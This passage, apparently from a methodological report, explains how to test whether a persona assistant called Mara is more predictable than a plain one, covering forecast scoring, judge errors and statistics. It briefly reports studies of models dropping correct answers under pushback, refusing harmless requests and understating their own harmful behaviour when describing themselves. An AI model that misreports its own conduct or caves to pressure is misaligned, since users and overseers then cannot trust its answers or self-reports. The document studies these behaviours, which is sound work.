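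The direct test is to collect forecasts and check them. Forecasters read a description of the configuration, and perhaps some sample conversations with it. For each new item, they give the probability of a particular behaviour, such as a 70% chance that Mara will offer the refund. The tester then runs every item many times, and a judge labels the responses. The forecasters can be customers, developers or another language model, but results for one group may not hold for the others.

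The tester should lock the forecasts before collecting any responses. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) describes a strict version of this, in which researchers predicted, from hours to weeks ahead, whether a model's answers would mention particular brands. They locked their predictions and set a pass mark in advance, which required the main method to score better than three simpler ones, including one that used only the overall rate. The main method passed in all four rounds that had a pass mark. The predictions came from statistical models that used earlier answers, which a new customer would not have.

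### Behaviour that users would recognise

A forecast is only useful if the judge and the user agree on whether it came true. Automatic measures of whether two answers match imperfectly reflect what users think. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected ten responses to each of 100 prompts from three small open models. They asked 2,976 people to rate on a six-point scale how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, and used the ratings to give each response a consistency score. The best existing automatic measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with these scores.

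The automatic measures did worse on real questions from chatbot users than on questions about a set passage of text. For pairs of responses from the Llama model, one measure's correlation with users' ratings was 0.70 on the real questions and 0.91 on the others. The responses averaged about 53 tokens, so these figures may not hold for long replies. The raters compared finished answers rather than predicting them, so the study measures how consistent an assistant seems to users, not how well they can foresee its behaviour.

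In the forecasting test, it is safer to ask about behaviour a customer would notice, such as whether the assistant offers a refund, than about how similar its wording is.

### Splitting the score in two

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability. If a forecaster gives a behaviour the probability $q$, the score for one draw is $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The tester averages this over draws and items, and a lower score is better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covers forecasts of real-world events, uses the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability.

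If the true probability is $p$, the expected score splits exactly into two parts:

$$E\big[(q-o)^2\big] = \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{assistant's variability}} + \underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{forecaster's error}}$$

Suppose an assistant answers yes 80% of the time. A perfect forecaster says 80% and gets an expected Brier score of 0.16. Nobody can expect a lower score, because the assistant's answers vary. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25, and the extra 0.09 comes from ignorance that a better description of the assistant could remove. A forecaster who says 100% scores 0.20. Counting right and wrong guesses would not distinguish this forecaster from the perfect one, since both expect a yes and are right 80% of the time.

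The variability part, $p(1-p)$, equals $(1-A)/2$, where $A$ is the pairwise agreement, so the tester can estimate it from the same draws. When the plain assistant said in eight draws out of ten that the old washing machine was worth repairing, its pairwise agreement was 0.644, which gives a variability of 0.178. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 on those draws, leaving 0.072 for the forecaster's error. That estimate is rough for one item, but the estimation errors average out over many items.

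Splitting the score also shows what a developer could fix. Take the earlier example of a plain assistant that gives its usual answer in 95% of draws but with no visible pattern across items, and let Mara be the assistant that gives the answer suiting her character in 80%. If forecasters say 50% for the plain assistant and 80% for Mara, the scores are:

| | Plain assistant | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's variability | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
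| Forecaster's error | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Mara's developer can improve her score only by making her answers more consistent. The plain assistant's developer could greatly improve that assistant's score by finding out what distinguishes the two halves and telling users.

### What the forecaster would have known anyway

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) had six models forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the average rate for every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models improved on this simple baseline by only 11% to 15%.

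A forecasting test of assistants needs the same comparison. The baseline forecaster knows how often assistants refuse, give way or recommend a repair on average, but nothing about this configuration. If $B_0$ is the baseline's score, $B$ the score of people who read the description, and $V$ the assistant's variability, the share of the removable error that the description removed is

$$\frac{B_0 - B}{B_0 - V}$$

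With $B_0 = 0.21$, $B = 0.18$ and $V = 0.16$, the description removed 60% of the removable error. The tester should also report all three scores, because this percentage becomes unstable when the baseline $B_0$ is close to the best possible score $V$.

Research on models' explanations of their own answers has developed a similar comparison. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which a forecaster reads a model's answer and explanation and predicts how it would answer a different question. The forecaster might predict accurately from the original answer alone, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test in which forecasters predict once before seeing the explanation and again afterwards. The same method works for personas if forecasters respond to the items first without Mara's description and then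 with it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the before-and-after comparison to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients with slightly different records had heart disease. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues then calculated how many errors a forecaster would remove by always naming the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B this was 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for explanations. For the larger Gemma 3 model it was 91.0%, compared with 34.9%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from what the forecasters didn't know, rather than from randomness in the models.

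General knowledge of AI assistants can be a strong baseline for predicting how a particular one will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 models did things such as abandoning correct answers under pushback, then tried to predict how each model's rate varied between situations. The average behaviour of the other models correlated with the real rates at 0.53. Predictions from another language model, which was given the model's identity and its record in other situations, correlated at only 0.28 to 0.30. What models said about themselves had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.04.

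The average of the other models had a correlation of 0.67 in tests of giving way to pushback, but −0.09 in one set of tests where models had to follow a company's policies while using tools. A description of a particular assistant can add much more where assistants differ. Correlation ignores the overall level of the forecasts, so a forecaster who halved every rate would get the same correlation. The Brier score would penalise that mistake.

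A plain assistant probably behaves more like other assistants than Mara does, so people who have used several chatbots may predict its behaviour well without reading a description of it. The baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each configuration.

### Giving both descriptions a fair chance

The plain assistant's system prompt may be empty. If forecasters read 400 words about Mara and nothing about the plain assistant, they will know more about Mara even if her character doesn't make her more predictable. One solution is to have a writer read the same number of practice conversations with each configuration, then describe each configuration at the same length and under the same headings. Other forecasters could see only what a customer would normally see. The matched descriptions test whether Mara's behaviour is easier to describe, and the customer's view tests whether people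 can foresee it in practice.

The assistant shouldn't write its own description. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with their answers to the same questions about AI agents in general.

The tester should also match the sample conversations with Mara and the plain assistant by subject and total length, since three long conversations may reveal more than three short ones. None of the samples should include items from the main test.

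The items should also not repeat the description. If forecasters have read that Mara never flatters anyone, asking whether she will flatter a customer mostly tests reading comprehension. Asking whether she will recommend an extended warranty on a kettle is better, because forecasters must infer what someone who hates waste and distrusts salesmen would advise. People who have seen both descriptions, but none of the answers, can rate how directly each description settles each item. The tester can then use items with similar ratings for both descriptions.

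The choice of items can have a larger effect than the description. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that followed from an earlier question. Without an explanation, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers altered the earlier question. People did best when the change was slight, such as replacing "all" with "some", partly because they could assume the model would give the same answer again.

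### Confident mistakes

In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made participants much more confident but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because the explanation included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

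Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more from explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of this gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's guess matched the person's only about 60% of the time, so a tester who wants to know what customers expect of Mara has to ask them.

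A vivid character may cause the same false confidence as a persuasive explanation. Readers of Mara's description might be 95% sure that she will criticise a terrible business plan, when the model's tendency to be polite leads her to praise it in 95% of draws. An average score can hide such cases. If forecasts for the plain assistant are 20 percentage points out on every item, their squared error averages 0.04. If forecasts for Mara are exact on 95% of items and 90 points out on the rest, their squared error also averages about 0.04. The second pattern is more dangerous because users take precautions when they are unsure.

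The tester can check for confident forecasts that turn out wrong by taking all the forecasts of at least 90% or at most 10% and counting how often the assistant did the opposite. If the forecasts are well calibrated, this should happen no more than 10% of the time. Mayne and colleagues looked for a similar problem and found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

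Earlier research found this kind of overconfidence in people's judgements of models' competence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They used 18,972 such responses to model how people generalise, then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best if people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. GPT-4's fit was the worst of the eight if people required 99% confidence, because its successes led them to trust it on questions it then got wrong. Its disadvantage in that strict case was slight, however, as all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392.

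Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that people had rated for difficulty. The models made more mistakes on harder tasks, as people would expect, but they also failed some of the easiest. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers might not check its answer to 3913 plus 92. These models are now obsolete, and the study measured correctness rather than character. The results are still a good reason to include easy, ordinary items in a forecasting test, because users are least likely to expect surprises on those items.

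People can apparently misjudge even characters they have written themselves. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The predictions differed significantly from the measured values on 11 of 15 traits. This is close to a forecasting test of personas, but the measured values came from the model's internal activity while it processed the prompt, not from its replies. The researchers also had to convert those values and people's ratings to a common scale, which may explain some of the mismatch. Showing participants a chart of the values increased their trust in the chatbot but did not change how often they revised their prompts.

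### Whether knowledge of a persona carries over

Someone who has learnt how Mara behaves on one model may expect her to behave the same way on the next. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related assumption, using formulas instead of human forecasters. The personas were kinds of people, such as someone with a high tolerance for risk, and covered 57 attributes. The study used seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. Each test changed one attribute and measured how far this shifted the log odds of the model choosing answer A over answer B.

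If $x$ is the size of this shift in the base model, the simplest forecast of the shift $y$ after post-training is $\hat y = gx$, with one multiplier $g$ for every attribute. A more detailed forecast uses a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of question. The researchers fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Leaving out the weights that balance the attributes and tasks, they scored the forecasts with

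$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum y^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who always predicts no effect. A single multiplier scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so the effects of a persona were fairly predictable on questions the formula had not seen. Separate multipliers added 0.031 for OLMo-3 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5. These were the only two statistically significant improvements, and only the one for OLMo-3 held up in every further check.

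The detailed patterns did not carry over well between models. When the researchers borrowed the separate multipliers from another pair and adjusted only their overall strength, forecasts were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant gains. After the researchers reworded the prompts, newly fitted multipliers forecast better than the old ones in all six pairs they tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did not make the forecasts worse.

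After rewording, the old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these mostly reflected a shared average. Removing that average lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. A developer who checks only that a persona has broadly the same effects on a new model could easily miss differences that matter for forecasting.

In the base models, adding or changing one trait in a full profile also had only 2% to 10% of the effect that trait had on its own. The profile's length or the trait's position may explain some of this drop. Either way, forecasters should see Mara's whole description, because the effect of "hates waste" on its own may not predict its effect among 400 other words.

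The study tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choosing between two fixed answers, and its formulas used information about the base model that no customer has, so it can't show how well people would forecast an assistant like Mara. Her developer can test whether people's knowledge of her carries over by keeping their original forecasts and scoring them again after rewording her description or changing the model. If the forecast error rises from 0.02 to 0.08 while Mara's variability stays the same, people's expectations of her are out of date.

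## Scoring the answers and analysing the differences

To score a forecast that Mara will offer a refund, a person or program must label whether her reply offers one. Testers also calculate agreement, flip rates and refusal rates from labels. If a judge mislabels Mara's replies more often than the plain assistant's, she can look less predictable when the two behave identically. With perfect labels, testers would still have to distinguish a real difference from chance variation in which questions and responses were sampled.

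### Labelling the decision

As with refusals, the label should record what the assistant decided, regardless of its tone. If tone also matters, it can have a separate label.

It is safest to score answers with a simple rule. The tester can ask both configurations to end each reply with a fixed line, such as "Verdict: repair", and have a program read it. Like any format instruction, this request needs the same wording and position in both configurations. Replies without the line should count as a separate outcome, since dropping them could remove an assistant's most confused replies from the results.

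A person or a language model has to read the reply to score some behaviour. The tester should then shuffle the replies from both configurations and remove names and system prompts, so that the judge doesn't know which one is Mara. The judge may still recognise her by her voice. To make this less likely, the tester can have another model restate each reply's decision in neutral words and show the judge only the restatement. Restating can turn a hesitant answer into a firm one, so people should compare a sample of originals and restatements from each configuration.

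### Random errors look like changed answers

Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of yes-or-no answers at random. When an assistant gives the same answer twice, the two labels will differ if the judge gets exactly one of them wrong. The probability of that is

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

so identical behaviour appears to differ in 9.5% of pairs, and a perfectly repeatable assistant gets a pairwise agreement of 0.905. The any-change share suffers much more. With five draws per item, about 23% of this assistant's items would show at least one change, and with 20 draws about 64% would.

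If the error rate is $e$ and the true agreement is $A$, the measured agreement is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 2e(1-e) + (1-2e)^2 A$$

If the judge's error rate is 5%, true agreements of 0.90 and 0.70 are measured as 0.82 and 0.66, so the judge's errors also shrink the measured difference between two assistants.

If the judge makes more mistakes on one configuration than on another, it can create a false gap between their scores. Suppose both assistants are perfectly repeatable, but the judge mislabels 2% of the plain assistant's answers and 10% of Mara's because her jokes make them harder to classify. The plain assistant scores 0.96 and Mara scores 0.82.

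Error rates vary between models. In Larsen's refusal study, the judge gave identical responses different labels for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

Testers can measure noise in the labels by having the judge label the same replies twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with 600 replies and got the same label 98.5% of the time. But relabelling can't reveal mistakes the judge makes every time, and those mistakes distort rates.

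### How a judge can create a false winner

Suppose Mara and the plain assistant each refuse 30% of a set of borderline requests. The judge recognises nearly all of the plain assistant's apologetic refusals but misses a fifth of Mara's blunt ones.

| | Plain assistant | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Refusals labelled correctly | 98% | 80% |
| Other replies labelled correctly | 98% | 98% |
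| Measured refusal rate | 30.8% | 25.4% |

Mara appears to refuse 5.4 points less often. Adding more requests would only make the tester more confident of this false result.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $q_1$ the share of refusals that the judge labels correctly and $q_0$ the share of other replies that it labels correctly, the corrected rate is

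$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For Mara this gives $(0.254 - 0.02)/0.78 = 0.30$, which is the correct value. The tester estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people label a sample of replies.

Labelling only the plain assistant's replies and using the results for both configurations would be a mistake, even though it would save money. Mara's corrected rate would then be $0.234/0.96 = 24.4\%$, and the false gap would grow slightly, to 5.6 points.

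Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one set of human labels between models can reverse a result. The correction divides by the judge's Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Fiedler had two judges mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Sharing the labels between the two models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the same judges' $J$ values were higher and differed much less between the models, so a judge that works well on one subject needs to be checked again on another.

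Ignoring the judge's errors is no better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that confidence intervals based on the judge's uncorrected labels never contained the true value when its bias was large.

### Checking the judge against people

People should label replies from every configuration without knowing which one produced them. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies, eight from each of six test conditions. With cut-off replies excluded, kappa was 0.63 among the four people and 0.70 between the judge and their majority label. Most of the judge's disagreements with the majority were in one direction and about equally common in every condition, so they should largely cancel when the tester compares two conditions.

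Eight replies per condition are too few to be sure how accurate a judge is. A judge could get all eight right and still have a true error rate as high as 31%. Lee and colleagues calculate that one fairly typical judge needs about 200 human-labelled replies before the interval for a corrected rate is narrower than 10 percentage points, even if the main test is unlimited in size.

Correcting pairwise agreement for the judge's errors takes even more labels. If the judge's error rate is 3% for both configurations and people label 200 replies from each, the two estimated error rates will differ by chance. For two very repeatable assistants, that chance difference alone gives the corrected difference in agreement a standard error of about 3 points. This is a strong practical reason to use a fixed verdict line, which a program can read almost without error.

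The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how people's mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. At least two people should label each reply, and the tester should report how often they disagree.

Using judges from several model families helps expose a shared bias. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, the Grok, Gemini and Fanar judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the ChatGPT judge did the reverse. But agreement among judges does not show that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on all seven sets of graded answers, language-model judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

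A judge can also rank replies sensibly while exaggerating the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a language model's ratings of computer code with one person's. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the two kinds of code was 2.8 times larger in the model's ratings. With one human rater and 20 pairs, nobody can tell whether the model overstated the gap or the person understated it. For a persona test, it is still worth checking whether the difference between Mara and the plain assistant is the same size in the judge's labels as in the human ones.

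Kaplan kept one judge and found that its randomness contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in the difference between two versions of a model, so more questions would help more than a better judge. Messing instead measured how far safety ratings shifted from judge to judge, and found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety test. Such a shift leaves the difference between two configurations unchanged if the judge is equally strict with both, but if it is stricter with one, adding questions will not correct the error.

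### Paired differences

Mara and the plain assistant should answer the same items. The tester then subtracts one score from the other on each item and averages the differences. Pairing removes much of the noise that comes from some items being harder than others. If the scores of each assistant have a standard deviation of 0.4 across items and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the differences is

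$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4} = 0.4$$

Without pairing it would be 0.57, and the tester would need twice as many items for the same precision.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming questions and models that answer about half of them correctly. Without pairing, two models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many draws as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

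The item is also the right unit for measuring uncertainty, because answers to rewordings of the same question are not independent. An assistant that is confused by the subject will probably do badly on all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large.

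Bootstrap resampling deals with this and works for any of the measures. From a test of 500 items, the tester picks 500 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the wordings and draws from both configurations for each item picked. The tester recalculates the difference between the configurations, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual draws instead would pair some draws with copies of themselves and make agreement too high.

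Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula works. Pairwise agreement and flip rates with matched controls are complicated enough to justify it. Every measure in the final report should have an interval, including those with uninteresting results.

The tester can check the whole procedure by comparing a configuration with itself. Kaplan took two independent samples from each of 40 versions of the test models, so the true difference within each pair was zero. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If the plain assistant differs significantly from itself much more often than that, something is wrong with the test.

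### How many items the test needs

For a paired comparison, the number of items needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If $s$ is 0.4 and $\delta$ is 5 points, $n = 7.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 502$, or about 500 items. Detecting 2.5 points would take about 2,000.

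Taking more draws on each item reduces only part of $s^2$. As Miller explains, the variance of the differences is

$$s^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true differences between items, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the sampling variances of the two configurations, and $K$ is the number of draws from each. Suppose $\omega^2$ is 0.06 and the sampling variances add up to 0.10.

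| Draws per item from each configuration | Variance $s^2$ | Items needed to detect 5 points | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 502 | 1,004 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 345 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 251 | 2,510 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 220 | 4,400 |

Even with unlimited draws, the tester would need 188 items. Extra draws are worthwhile if good items take a lot of work to write. Otherwise, it is more efficient to write more items and take only the few draws needed to measure repeatability.

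These figures depend on $s$, which is unknown until there is some data, so a small pilot is useful. Kaplan's results show how much $s$ can vary. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the test could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was between about 6.5 and 11 points. The greater precision near 100% is partly misleading, because a model already close to the top has little room to improve. Questions on which both configurations start well away from 0% and 100% are more informative.

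### Personas are a sample too

When the question is about persona-rich configurations in general, the number of personas also limits the precision. Suppose personas lower the flip rate by an amount that varies from one persona to another, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average effect of four personas then has a standard error of

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{4}} = 3 \text{ points}$$

however many items the tester uses. Item noise comes on top of this. With 500 items the total would be at most 3.5 points, and with 5,000 it would be at most 3.1, so collecting ten times the data would barely help.

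Four personas give only a rough estimate of how much personas vary, so the 95% interval has to be wider than usual, about ±9.5 points. Detecting an average effect of 5 points would take about 14 personas, even with unlimited items.

Messing makes the same argument about prompts and judges. If a test ignores how results vary with the choice of prompts and judges, its intervals narrow as items are added but do not move closer to the true value, so they miss it increasingly often.

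A developer who has already chosen Mara can ignore the variation between personas, because the question is only about her. Messing treats a factor as a random sample only if the conclusion has to extend beyond the cases in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for test items in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

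### Many tests and claims of no difference

A comparison of personas usually involves several measures. If a tester checks each of ten independent measures at the 5% level and nothing really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. Holm's method keeps this chance to at most 5%. The tester compares the smallest of the $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can apply the correction to every comparison.

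Whether a difference is significant after correcting for multiple tests depends on which tests are grouped together. Gupta and colleagues found a difference between two models when they moved the format instruction, with a p-value of 0.0059. This was below the threshold of 0.0167 for a group of six main tests, but above the threshold of 0.0021 for a group of all 41 comparisons. Their argument for the smaller group is reasonable, since the larger one included replications and minor checks, but a tester who chooses the group after seeing the p-values can often get the answer they prefer. Huang and Zhang acknowledge a version of this problem, as they chose their nine main tests after a first look at the data.

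A tester can also influence the results through the choice of judge. Messing cites research in which someone could have reversed 68% of statistically significant effects by picking the labelling model and prompt to suit their purpose. The tester should therefore write down the main measures, the judge and its instructions before collecting any responses.

Claiming that two configurations are practically the same requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. The tester decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, such as 5 points either way, and checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end of the range at the 5% level.

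Gupta and colleagues had set an equivalence range of ±4.5 points. In free-text answers, moving the format instruction changed one Qwen model's rate of giving way by 0.7 points, and the equivalence test confirmed that the effect was negligible. In a smaller multiple-choice test, the same model's rate fell by 7.8 points. That change was not significant either, but its interval was far too wide to rule out a real effect. Huang and Zhang call such results "unresolved". Showing that two configurations are equivalent within 5 points takes about 550 items if the standard deviation is 0.4 and the true difference is zero, slightly more than detecting a 5-point difference.

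### When average answers differ

A study that reports agreement between refusal decisions should also report the refusal rate, along with any other average that affects how consistent an assistant looks, such as how often it says yes.

It also helps to group items by how settled each configuration was in a separate set of screening draws. Using the same draws to sort the items and to measure consistency would be circular, because an item that happened to get five matching answers would count as settled and then score as perfectly consistent. Take the earlier example in which 40% of items were near the plain assistant's boundary and only 10% were near Mara's. In a test of 500 items, the groups might look like this:

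| | Mara settled | Mara unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain assistant settled** | 280 | 20 |
| **Plain assistant unsettled** | 170 | 30 |

Mara will probably resist pushback better on the 170 items where only she is settled, simply because she has a firm view on them. The 280 items where both are settled and the 30 where neither is settled allow a fairer comparison of firmness, because the two start from a similar position. Thirty items is too few for a precise answer, so the tester might add more items where neither is settled.

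An overall figure is a weighted average of the effects in the groups. Huang and Zhang write it as

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_b w_b\,\Delta_b$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the average effect in group $b$ and $w_b$ is that group's share of the items. In the example, where the effect was 50 points on unsettled items and 10 on settled ones, each assistant's own shares gave 26 points for the plain assistant and 14 for Mara. If the tester gives unsettled items a weight of 25% for both, each gets $0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 10 = 20$ points and the difference disappears. Both comparisons are useful, since customers would experience the 14 and the 26.

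The tester should fix the weight of each type of question before the test, preferably to match the mix of questions that real users ask. A persona that does well on opinion questions and badly on factual ones could win or lose depending on how many of each the tester counts.

### A profile or a single score

Separate results are usually more informative than a total. When Kaplan deliberately trained a model on harmful medical advice, an early test of seven kinds of behaviour showed the clearest shifts in two of them, but the overall score did not move. A total for Mara could hide a serious weakness in the same way. It would also make the weakness harder to fix, because a developer who sees only that her total fell by three points can't tell that she is refusing too many harmless questions.

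Another reason to keep results separate is that a model can behave differently under different settings. Kaplan's model seemed almost unaffected by training in which three quarters of the answers were harmful when step-by-step reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. Averaging the two results would not describe the model's behaviour under either setting.

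The best argument for a total score is that a purchaser has to choose one assistant. Anyone who picks Mara over the plain assistant has decided that her strengths outweigh her weaknesses, even without writing down any weights. Writing the weights down in advance lets other people check the reasoning and stops a preference for one persona from influencing them. The most defensible total is an estimate of what each assistant's behaviour will cost the purchaser. Minimum standards, such as refusing clearly dangerous requests, should stay outside the total so that charm cannot make up for failing them.

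### A worked report

Suppose a hardware shop compares Mara with a plain assistant on the same model, using invented numbers throughout. The tester used 500 everyday questions with two possible verdicts to measure agreement and forecasts, and 300 harmless requests that sounded risky to measure refusals. The pushback test used 380 factual questions that both assistants first answered correctly and 75 that both first answered wrongly. A program read the verdict lines, and two people who did not know which configuration had produced each response labelled the refusals. Almost no answers changed in the matched controls, so the tester did not need to subtract the control rate from the pushback figures.

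| Measure | Plain assistant | Mara | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement, same wording | 0.86 | 0.81 | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) | 0.001 |
| Pairwise agreement, different wordings | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 (−0.04 to +0.02) | 0.51 |
| Right answers dropped after a bare challenge | 14% | 8% | −6 points (−10 to −2) | 0.003 |
| Wrong answers corrected after good evidence | 58% | 51% | −7 points (−16 to +2) | 0.13 |
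| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 7% | +3 points (+0.2 to +5.8) | 0.036 |
| Customers' forecasts (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.02) | <0.001 |

Three differences remain significant after Holm's correction. Mara is less repeatable than the plain assistant when a customer asks exactly the same question again, but she gives up fewer right answers under pressure, and customers predict her behaviour better. Her Brier score is lower because the forecasters' error contributes only 0.075 to it, compared with 0.14 for the plain assistant. This outweighs the greater variability of her answers, which contributes 0.095, compared with 0.07.

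The agreement between different wordings is practically the same for both assistants. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.035 to +0.015, which is within the ±0.05 range the tester had set in advance. Customers who phrase a question in their own way would therefore hardly notice Mara's lower repeatability.

The refusal result has a p-value below 0.05 but fails Holm's correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0167. It is a reason to run a larger test of refusals, but the shop should not announce that Mara refuses more. The evidence result is unresolved. Mara may be more stubborn when she is wrong, which would be an unwelcome side effect of her firmness. Finding out would take about 250 suitable questions instead of 75.

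To choose an assistant, the shop estimates what each one's mistakes would cost per 1,000 conversations. It expects 100 customers to challenge a right answer, 100 to ask a harmless question that sounds risky, and 50 to offer good evidence against a wrong answer. It puts the cost of a wrong final answer at $10 and of a needless refusal at $4, and assigns no direct cost to repeatability or forecastability. The plain assistant's mistakes would cost $366 ($140 + $16 + $210), and Mara's would cost $353 ($80 + $28 + $245).

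Mara costs $13 less than the plain assistant, but the unresolved measure could easily reverse this. If her true rate of correcting wrong answers is 16 percentage points lower than the plain assistant's, the lower end of the interval, she would cost $32 more. She would also lose her advantage if more than about 69 in 1,000 customers offered good evidence against a wrong answer. The shop can reasonably choose Mara on these figures, particularly if it values customers knowing what to expect, but it should test her response to evidence further before relying on her.

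The results apply only to this persona, on this model and with these kinds of question. Without a rules-only arm, the shop can't tell whether Mara's character or an instruction in her description made her firmer.

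## What comparisons of persona and no-persona assistants have found

Several research groups have tested the same models with and without a persona, but few set out to measure predictability. Most measured accuracy, obedience to instructions or agreement with the user. Their results still provide some evidence on the concerns that character traits can conflict with instructions, give users something to exploit and fade over long conversations. There is much less evidence on the hope that a character helps people predict what an assistant will do.

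### Following instructions while playing a role

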